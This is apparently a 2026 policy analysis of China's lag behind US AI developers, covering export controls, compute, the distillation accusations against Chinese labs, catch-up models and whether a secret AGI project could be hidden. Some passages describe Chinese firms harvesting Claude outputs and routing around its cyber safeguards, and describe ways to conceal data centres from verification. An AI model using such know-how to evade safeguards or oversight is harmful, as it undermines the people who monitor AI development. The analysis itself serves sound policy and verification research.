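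A rule that took effect on 19 November went much further. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, the rule covers foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with more compute than about 750 H100s. Operators with existing customers had 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027 according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The bureau will decide each case separately, so the rule could amount to anything from an inconvenience to a ban.

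Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents compute and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could stretch to 12 or more if the company lost all access to foreign compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

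Doubling the interval between releases would raise Moonshot's average lag by about three months, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, because the lag grows between releases. China's lag would grow by less if DeepSeek or Alibaba released a good model between Moonshot's releases. But Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Alibaba also relies heavily on foreign data centres, so the rule could delay several developers at once.

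Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. One of Reuters' sources said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule does not explain the whole delay, because it had been in force for only a week when Reuters published, and the same source said that American safeguards against distillation had already held the model up. All these accounts come from unnamed people, and a Chinese developer has some reason to blame Washington for a late model. There is stronger evidence of the rule's effect in a Bloomberg report, cited by Tom's Hardware, that Asian data centres now have spare capacity.

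### Do export controls hold China back?

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's production figures. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This fits Epoch's figures only if the count is limited to chips that Huawei can make with Chinese memory. If all its chips are counted, a hundredfold increase would put Huawei far ahead of Nvidia's 2026 output, but an increase that large isn't going to happen by 2027 on either count.

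Critics reply that controls push China to build its own chips. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion article from August 2025, cites GLM-4.5 as evidence. Z.ai released the model about six months after the US government sanctioned the company. The article stresses that the model ran on only eight Nvidia H20 chips, but that figure doesn't show how many chips Z.ai needed to train it. Z.ai's trouble with GLM-5.5 a year later also suggests that American restrictions were still affecting the company.

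The critics' better evidence comes from the chip market. Chan reports that Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese chips had 41% in 2025. Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their output of advanced silicon wafers fivefold within two years. Chan thinks both sides are partly right, because the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading the world by 2030, so the controls would be responsible only for speeding up that effort.

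The two sides therefore disagree partly about timing. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" because it should show whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. In VOA's report, Chan expects the gap in models to widen in the near term, but Chinese AI to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. Epoch expects Huawei's output to stay far below Nvidia's through 2030. Even if China's memory production grew much faster than expected, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

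After 2030 the forecasts become much less certain. Huawei plans to make denser chips without better lithography machines by stacking layers of logic, but the first Ascend chip to use the technique is due only in 2030. Chan says a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine, with commercial use probably years away. One commenter in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, if China masters these machines while American developers run short of power.

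The effect of export controls on how far China is behind when AGI arrives depends on the date. If AGI comes in 2028, the controls will have had time to limit China's compute but not to spur a Chinese industry that can replace Nvidia. If it comes around 2050, the date the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect if AGI comes this century at all, the controls could have shortened China's lag if they brought Chinese chipmaking forward by several years. The Metaculus median, November 2030, is close to the date when the controls might start to shorten the lag rather than lengthen it. People who expect AGI soon therefore have more reason to favor strict controls than people who expect it late, even if they agree about chips.

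### Money

American companies also spend far more than Chinese ones. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. Another estimate puts the Chinese total as high as $98 billion, so the American total was about 4 to 9 times larger. The ratio probably rose in 2026. According to Chan, the same four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba plans to spend just over $53 billion across three years.

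A dollar also buys less in China. If Huawei's newest chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it does less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300. The two chips have about the same memory speed per dollar, so Chinese companies are at less of a disadvantage when running models.

The gap in spending makes it hard to say how much of China's chip shortage comes from export controls. Without controls, Chinese companies could have bought Nvidia's chips, but on these budgets they would still have bought far fewer than their American rivals. They might, however, have spent more if the best chips had been for sale.

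### People

According to Qian, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian gives this figure in reply to the claim that China has an advantage in talent, which people usually support by listing prominent researchers who returned to China, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and can offer fewer chips for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

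The figure of 87 covers only people who had already moved to the United States, so it leaves out good researchers who never left China. Chan notes that by one count Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. DeepSeek's small staff may also be a sign of efficiency, since the company has stayed within months of companies many times its size. China probably has enough talented people to remain a close follower. But the main constraint is chips, which researchers need to test their ideas, so having more researchers would not remove it.

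### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian counters that China has less per person, that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that electricity cannot substitute for advanced chips. The point about chips is much stronger than the one about electricity per person, which is weak because a data centre can draw on the whole grid.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power for its equipment. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would together need about 1.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. China can supply that easily. Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, but a lack of electricity is clearly not the reason.

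Cheap power helps China run inefficient chips, and Luong reports that some provinces have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. The strongest argument for a Chinese advantage concerns later years. If American developers can get chips but not the power to run them, their growth will slow, while China could use new chips as fast as it made them. This would reduce g₁ in the formula above and shorten the lag. But China would first need a large supply of chips.

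### Data

According to Qian, China gains little from the extra data it is said to have through state surveillance and a huge online population, because developers in both countries start from much the same internet text, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Chinese companies also have little reason to share their private data with one another. Progress increasingly comes from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model particular skills. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Post-training needs specially prepared tasks and examples, and China's industry for producing them is at an early stage.

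Luong gives the strongest reply, which is about data from factories instead of the internet. China has an enormous manufacturing industry, and as its companies put AI into machines and robots, they collect records of physical work that American developers can't easily get. Chip controls do little to stop this. Such data could give China a real advantage in robotics, but how much it would help with AGI depends on how AGI is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, so factory data would help little. Metaculus' stricter question requires a system that can assemble a model car, so the data could help much more there.

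## Copying the leader, and whether a follower can overtake

China's best models have stayed about nine months closer to the frontier than the largest known training runs of 2025 would imply. Better methods, learning from American models, or both could explain this. The explanation matters because copying can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it.

### What a follower can take

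A published paper gives the follower an idea and some evidence that it works. Sometimes a product launch is enough to do this. The follower still needs the chips, data and skill to use the idea. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model, four months later. This suggests that knowing an approach works saves a lot of time, although American agencies now attribute part of R1's reasoning ability to distillation.

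Ideas also travel from the follower to the leader. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that Moonshot planned to publish a research paper alongside the weights of Kimi K3. If both sides adopt a method, each gets more out of its chips, and the ratio R of their effective compute doesn't change.

People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Judging by Qian's figures, few Chinese-origin researchers leave American institutions, though even one senior researcher can take a great deal of knowledge with them. Moving between American companies is easier, which may be one reason those companies overtake each other so often.

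Open weights give the follower a complete working model, but not the data or methods that produced it, or the chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so running it takes a lot of hardware. American developers keep the weights of their best models private, so China gains little from them this way. Countries further behind gain much more, because the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A country with no frontier developer can therefore run a model close to the frontier. If developers kept publishing weights up to and including AGI, any state with enough chips could have a copy within months of the first AGI, without building one itself.

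Theft gives the follower an exact copy of a model, possibly one the leader hasn't released. The Washington Times (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, which sells security products, linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies. That figure covers attacks, so it doesn't show how many succeeded or whether anyone obtained a model's weights. The risk could still be serious, since one success would be enough.

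### The accusations about distillation

In distillation, the stronger model can supply answers to train on, write practice tasks, or grade the weaker model's attempts. The follower gains skill but not the stronger model's weights, so it still needs its own model and the computing power to train it. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

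In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of a request and the model's reply. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month.

The White House then took up the complaint. In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, claimed that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3. *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI's growing 'industrial distillation' problem* (Nusca, 2026) adds that the Treasury Secretary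 was considering sanctions against the company. Kratsios still defended the technique, saying that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. Their joint statement, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation "the core" of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also claim it makes development "significantly shorter", but give no figure in months.

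Some dates in the agencies' statement don't fit together. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for later versions of V3, so the error may be only in the dates.

Two days or two weeks of heavy use would look very different in a raw total, so the counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are easier to compare as daily averages:

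| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusation when TechInformed covered it. The denials have come mainly from the Chinese government. Its embassy in Washington called the charges against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". China's Commerce Ministry said that the accusations lacked any evidence and that many American companies distill Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. After the September statement,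 Beijing again rejected the claims and called distillation a common practice, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

The ministry also pointed to the short time between American and Chinese releases, presumably because it leaves little room for copying. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3. Moonshot probably couldn't have trained a model of that size in that time, so K3 is probably not mainly a copy of Fable. But Moonshot could have added Fable's outputs late in training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The American agencies also list more than a dozen older models that Moonshot used.

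Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the distillation claims are "still contested allegations". Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter export controls, so it has reasons to stress the problem. However, OpenAI complained separately, and Anthropic's counts are specific enough that getting them badly wrong would embarrass the company. Large-scale distillation probably did happen, but it is much harder to determine how much it helped.

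### How much distillation adds

Anthropic reports that in its own experiments distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and work as an agent, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It doesn't say how large the uplift was. scaling01 thinks distillation accounts for some of China's progress but that outsiders don't know how much.

The number of exchanges is a poor substitute. Alibaba collected more than six times as many as Moonshot between May and July, yet Moonshot's K3 stood out from earlier Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. How a developer uses the answers, and how good its own model is, must matter a great deal.

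The chip figures give a rough upper estimate of distillation's effect. If Chinese methods were otherwise exactly as good as American ones, distillation would account for the whole nine months. It would account for less if Chinese methods were better, or if the American run used for the comparison was inefficient.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses possible evidence of distillation in the pattern of K3's strengths. K3 did much worse on cybersecurity than its general scores would suggest. A model distilled from Claude would be expected to have this weakness, because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so Claude's answers would contain few good examples to train on.

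Some evidence supports this. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to American models with weaker safeguards. Z.ai evidently thought the missing answers mattered.

But Anthropic also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about cybersecurity, because general reasoning carries over. If so, blocking requests would leave the distilled model with a smaller weakness in cyber tasks than the argument requires. Z.ai's models also show little sign of such a weakness. GLM-5.2 lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, close to its overall lag of six months.

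K3's results also have simpler explanations. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned it to popular benchmarks, which would raise its general scores without improving everything else. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested cybersecurity, so the company may not have worked on it much. The cybersecurity results are consistent with distillation, but they would look much the same without it.

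A better test would be whether China's lag grows as American developers make their models harder to distill. But the American rule on foreign data centres took effect in November 2026, soon after Anthropic added new safeguards. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

### Why closing the gap is different from overtaking

In July 2026, scaling01 fitted trend lines to scores on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027, with Moonshot passing Anthropic as early as February 2027. But on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Chinese trend line never crossed the American one.

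scaling01 prefers Epoch's index, partly because Artificial Analysis gives a lot of weight to short programming tasks. But there is a problem with the first forecast even if the index is fine. It assumes that whatever made the follower faster while it was behind will still make it faster once it is in front. scaling01 suggests several reasons for the fast Chinese progress, including distillation and the fact that the frontier shows everyone else which direction to go in. Neither would help a developer that had reached the front.

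A simple model shows how this can mislead. Suppose the leader's score rises by v points a year, and the follower would manage u points a year by itself. Copying adds q points a year for every point of the gap, because there is more to copy when the leader is further ahead. If the gap is G points, it changes at a yearly rate of

v − u − qG

and stops changing when

G = (v − u) / q

In an invented case, v is 14, u is 8 and q is 1, and the gap starts at 14 points. At first the follower gains 22 points a year, compared with the leader's 14, and after a year the gap is down to about 9 points. The gap continues to shrink but never falls below 6 points, or about five months of the leader's progress. A straight line through the first two readings would wrongly predict that the follower overtakes in less than two more years. If copying became twice as effective, the gap would settle at 3 points, and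 the follower would still be behind.

In this model, the follower overtakes the leader only if u is greater than v, that is, if it would be faster than the leader even without copying.

A follower can copy several leaders and combine their strengths. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, its K3 model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, further training can also take a model beyond the one it learned from. But the follower has to do this further training on its own chips, so that training counts towards u.

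A new method could raise u, though Justin Lin thought it unlikely that a Chinese company would overtake the leader with one in the next few years. The leader might also copy the method, which would shorten the follower's advantage. More computing power would raise u for longer, but Huawei's expected output makes a Chinese advantage in chips very unlikely before 2030.

A pause or a serious accident at the leader would lower v instead. For China to pass the United States this way, every American developer near the frontier would have to slow down, since otherwise another would take the lead. The follower would also close the last part of the gap more slowly than the first, because it would have less left to copy.

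Theft would cut the gap to zero at once, but it would not change u or v. In the invented case, the gap would grow back to 2.4 points, or two months of the leader's progress, within six months. A thief would gain most by stealing AGI itself, or a model very close to it. To get ahead after an earlier theft, the thief would have to develop the stolen model faster than its owner did, perhaps by putting a whole country's chips into one project or by skipping safety tests. scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough testing could add about a month to the gap, so skipping tests would not make up for a large shortage of chips.

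Followers sometimes overtake, as Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026. Anthropic could buy the same chips as OpenAI, and its scores had been rising faster, so its u in the model was greater than OpenAI's v. No Chinese developer has shown a faster rise on Epoch's index than the leading American company. Z.ai's scores have risen by 16.2 points a year, slightly faster than OpenAI's but slower than Anthropic's.

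### When AI speeds up AI research

So far v has been constant. It would rise if AI systems did more of the work of building their successors.

Suppose China is eight months behind the leader and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so the gap is about 9 points. If AI then doubles the leader's pace and the lag stays at eight months, the gap grows to almost 19 points, or sixteen months of progress at the old pace. China still reaches each level eight months after the leader, but the leader's advantage during those months is about twice as large.

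The lag itself may also change, depending on when the follower speeds up. If the leader reaches AGI a year after its pace doubles, the possibilities include:

| What the follower does | Its lag at AGI |
|---|---|
| Never speeds up | 20 months |
| Doubles its pace on reaching the level at which the leader did | 8 months |
| Doubles its pace at the same time as the leader | 4 months |

Amodei dates a drastic speed-up from this loop to about the summer of 2026. METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 and Anthropic has risen steeply on Epoch's index, which also suggests a speed-up. Models can clearly do some of the work. Clark describes how K3 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for AI chips. Moonshot reported that the compiler performed as well as or better than standard ones, but did not say that it had used the compiler to train models.

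Other evidence suggests that the loop had not sped up progress much by mid-2026. scaling01 sees only one clear change of pace at the frontier in about five years and attributes it to reasoning models, which are a new method rather than a sign that AI has taken over research. If American developers had a strong loop that Chinese developers lacked, their lead should have been growing, but on the Artificial Analysis index the leading Chinese developers had been improving faster than the Americans since the autumn of 2025.

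Most of this evidence predates the speed-up that Amodei describes, or covers only its first weeks. A trend fitted over several years could easily hide a change in the last few months. Amodei can see what happens inside Anthropic, which outsiders can't, but he is also arguing for a policy that depends on his claim. One can reasonably take seriously the possibility of a loop over the next few years without assuming that the leader's pace has already doubled.

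The main argument against expecting the loop to lengthen the lag is that the follower also benefits from the leader's faster progress. If the leader releases better models more often, the follower can learn from them and use them to do its own research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training environments and to study new model designs. K3 was also about as good as Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. If Chinese developers can get most of the help from AI that American developers get, the four-month case becomes more realistic than the 20-month one.

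But rivals can distill only the models they can use. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it has not opened to the public. Its employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and the public first got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. If the February version was already as good as the one Anthropic later launched, anyone relying on distillation had to wait three and a half months to start collecting answers, and then still had to train a model on them.

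If the leader doubled its pace, it would make twice as much progress in those months. Chips would also limit how much a follower could gain from the leader's models, since researchers need computing power to test the ideas that AI helps them produce. If the leader kept its strongest models for its own research, rivals would have to learn from weaker ones and would have more reason to steal the strongest models' weights.

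## What rival governments are trying to build, and what could be hidden

The lags calculated so far assume the rival is trying to build AGI. Several companies in China say they are, but the government's published plans mostly concern something else. Governments can keep plans secret, so the published ones may be incomplete.

### What Beijing has written down

Chan testified to the House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology that improves many industries. The main national programme, the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, fits this description. According to Luong, it organises Chinese AI policy around widespread adoption and sets targets for using AI in science, industry and public services.

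China's current five-year plan, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium reads "explore" as a hedge, perhaps because Beijing doubts that scaling up present methods is the only route to more general AI. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the reference takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* says that much of the rest of the plan's language on AI development repeats the AI Plus initiative almost word for word.

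Even that half-sentence may not be about AGI. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, puts "general" before "artificial", and a commenter on the forum post argues that it is better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Luong says that Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable AI, without requiring it to match human intelligence. The commenter adds that the term has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another commenter replies that a five-year plan matters more than those documents because officials' promotion usually depends on its goals. That is a fair point, but an official told to "explore" has very little to achieve.

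Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan also prioritises the army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, which combines AI with autonomous weapons and networked information. A military could pursue these capabilities without trying to build AGI.

Luong leaves open whether China focuses on spreading AI through its economy by preference or because it is short of chips. If the shortage is the reason, more chips would give China the means to pursue AGI and also make it want to pursue it more.

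### What the companies want

Chinese company leaders are much more direct. Chan writes in *Does China care about AGI?* (February 2026) that they and their researchers talk openly about AGI, and his testimony names DeepSeek and Alibaba as examples. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* criticises Western observers for treating DeepSeek as the only Chinese laboratory focused on AGI. It quotes Zhang Peng, chief executive of Z.ai, on how he expects to build it. "First, you build a brain," he says, and then you give it hands and feet. The system acts in the world and receives the results as a signal: "I immediately receive this signal, learn again, and modify my model."

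Zhang is pursuing AGI through robots, which Beijing also wants. Chan reports that AI for robots and other machines is a major priority of the five-year plan and a key target for a $138 billion state venture fund. Money meant for factories could therefore help a company that aims to build AGI.

Local governments also help. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes AGI initiatives in Wuhan, where computing centres were expected to reach a combined 30 exaflops (30 billion billion calculations a second) in 2025. If that figure uses the number format in which an H100 does about a thousand trillion calculations a second, it equals about 30,000 H100s, or 1.5% of China's total. That much computing power is useful, but far too little for a frontier project.

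Any one of its companies could bring China to AGI without the government ever making that a goal. Beijing's aims matter mainly because they affect how many chips and how much money the companies get. Suppose China's best developer has a fifth of the country's chips and the government gives it the rest. Its compute rises fivefold, which by the earlier formula, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, shortens its lag by

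ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.59 years, or about seven months

That equals China's average lag on Epoch's index. The real gain would be smaller, because the chips differ in make and location, and every other Chinese developer would have to stop work.

Beijing can change course quickly. Trivium notes that AI agents made it into the five-year plan only months after they became popular. Beijing has also responded quickly on a larger scale in chips. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make China largely self-sufficient in chips, and the program sped up after two rounds of American restrictions.

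There is no sign of a similar programme for AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China is racing to AGI, and finds the sceptic more convincing. The believer can cite the high-level meetings and investment promises that followed DeepSeek's success in 2025, but most of that enthusiasm went into applications, including air conditioners with DeepSeek built in, and the state didn't pool the country's resources behind one AGI effort. The debate predates the new five-year plan, but the plan's half-sentence barely changes the conclusion.

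### Washington's plans, and how each side reads the other

An official American body proposed an AGI race before any Chinese document did. In its 2024 annual report, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The recommendation does not bind Congress. The commission defined AGI strictly, as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

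The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* instead left private companies to make most of the advances, encouraged open-weight models, and directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Since then, Washington's most forceful steps have been the restrictions on chips and foreign data centres, which hold rivals back without creating a national AGI project.

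Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that the United States could gather the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips for a national project. In 100 days, they could do 3 × 10²⁹ calculations, about 600 times as many as xAI used for Grok 4. If a Chinese push for AGI provoked an American one on this scale, both countries might reach AGI sooner without China getting any closer to being first.

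Each side can find evidence that the other is racing. American officials talk of an "AI arms race", and ChinaTalk quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". A Chinese analyst could cite the commission's proposal or *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which discusses how to protect such a project from spies and was published with passages blacked out. Neither document committed the US government to anything, and half a sentence in a five-year plan doesn't commit China to an AGI race either.

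A mistaken estimate of a rival's spending can become partly true, because the rival responds to decisions based on it. Suppose the United States and China each spend 10 units on AGI whatever happens, plus half of what they think the other spends. If both judge correctly, each spends 20. If the United States overestimates Chinese spending by 10, it spends more, China responds, and spending settles at about 26.7 for the United States and 23.3 for China. Chinese spending has risen by 3.3 units, a third of the original error.

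The numbers are invented, but something similar has happened with chips. American restrictions sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency, and Americans can now cite that drive as proof of Chinese ambition. The Chinese government has reacted much less over AGI itself, at least in public.

### What a secret project would need

To be far ahead in secret, a state would need a great many chips, or much better methods than anyone else has. The chips would need electricity, cooling, a building, and people to install and run them.

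Chip sales leave records that can be used to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use these data in *How to Catch a GPU*. They think much of the remainder could be traced too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for worldwide, and they treat that number as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. It is slightly below the capacity of Colossus 2, which is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch's figures.

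The records are much worse for China. About 1.1 million of the untraced chips are attributed to China as a whole, without a named owner. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, less than half its median estimate of the true total. Outsiders therefore know roughly how many chips China has, but they often don't know who has them.

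Large buildings are easier to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that satellites can pick out a big data centre by its cooling equipment. This works less well for smaller sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten show:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Outward appearance | Can satellites identify it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant beside a fairly small building | Usually |
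| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

The 10 MW threshold is based mainly on one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, but four is a tiny sample. Intelligence agencies may do better than the program, and researchers working from public sources may do worse. Epoch, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, says that data centres under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI compute and that some sites will be too obscure to find.

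A state can also hide a site deliberately, for example by building it underground. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that methods for finding underground construction may not show whether it is a data centre. They estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, which would stand out in electricity records. But foreigners can't demand those records, and a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could supply that much power without using the grid. Many small sites would be even harder to find, though training one model across them is more difficult.

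China has failed to keep large construction projects secret before. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how private organisations used satellite pictures to expose missile sites Beijing had not disclosed. Outsiders already map Chinese data centres too, as in Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), though Strider sells this kind of intelligence.

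Researchers, operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors are also among the people who could reveal an undeclared site, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking suppliers' statements and documents. Hiring is a weaker clue, because DeepSeek has stayed near the frontier with a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. A state could recruit that many people fairly quietly, although people would notice the absence of well-known researchers.

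Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The AI Futures Project reached a similar range while planning a possible agreement between the United States and China. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence. If the world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents, China could divert 20,000 to 280,000 of them. The estimate assumes the US enforces the agreement competently. Without an agreement, China could hide more because there would be no inspectors, but it would have less reason to do so.

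A project of that size would have trouble keeping up. The table compares it with a leader that uses all of Colossus 2, has equally good methods and increases its effective compute 15-fold a year. The last column assumes that the leader reaches AGI in two years and that the hidden project can't add chips without being noticed, so its effective compute grows only threefold a year, through better methods.

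| Hidden H100-equivalents | Lag if its compute grows as fast as the leader's | Lag if it can't add chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21 months | 7.3 years |
| 100,000 | 11 months | 5.2 years |
| 280,000 | 6 months | 4.3 years |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the plan, gives a hidden project a lower chance of success. It reports that a country hiding 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. That estimate assumes an agreement that also limits the progress a secret project could copy.

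A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need methods 12 times as efficient as the leader's to catch up, which is more than two years of progress at the usual rate. A secret breakthrough of that size is possible, but the researchers would have to find it with few chips for experiments.

A government could hide what a data centre is used for more easily than it could hide the building, because satellites can photograph cooling equipment but not calculations. If Beijing secretly took over a fifth of China's chips, the project would have about 400,000 H100-equivalents, a third as many as Colossus 2. By the same formula, it would be five months behind the leader if their compute grew equally fast. But Chinese companies would lose that capacity, and their customers might notice slower service or late models.

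The United States could hide a project more easily than China could, because a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 5% of China's total AI computing power but only 0.7% of America's. Chinese analysts therefore have at least as much reason to worry about a secret programme as American analysts do.

### How much a missing sign counts

Finding no sign of a secret project is evidence against it only if a real project would probably have left one. Let d be the chance that a search would have found the project if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, finding nothing changes the odds that the project exists as follows:

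new odds = old odds × (1 − d)

Suppose someone starts with a 5% belief that a rival has a secret project:

| Chance that the search would have found it | Belief after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 15% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

The first row roughly describes a public dataset. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its list covers 10% to 20% of existing systems, so a system's absence from the list is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist. A thorough satellite search for a huge, unconcealed data centre would be closer to the last row.

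Using several searches to find a hidden project helps only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent searches that each have a 50% chance of finding the project would all miss it one time in eight. But if moving the project underground defeats all three, they may be worth little more than one.

China's five-year plan gives AGI only half a sentence. That is good evidence that no national mobilisation for AGI is under way, because Beijing would have to instruct ministries and provinces to carry one out. The plan would leave out a secret programme anyway, so the brief mention is poor evidence against one.

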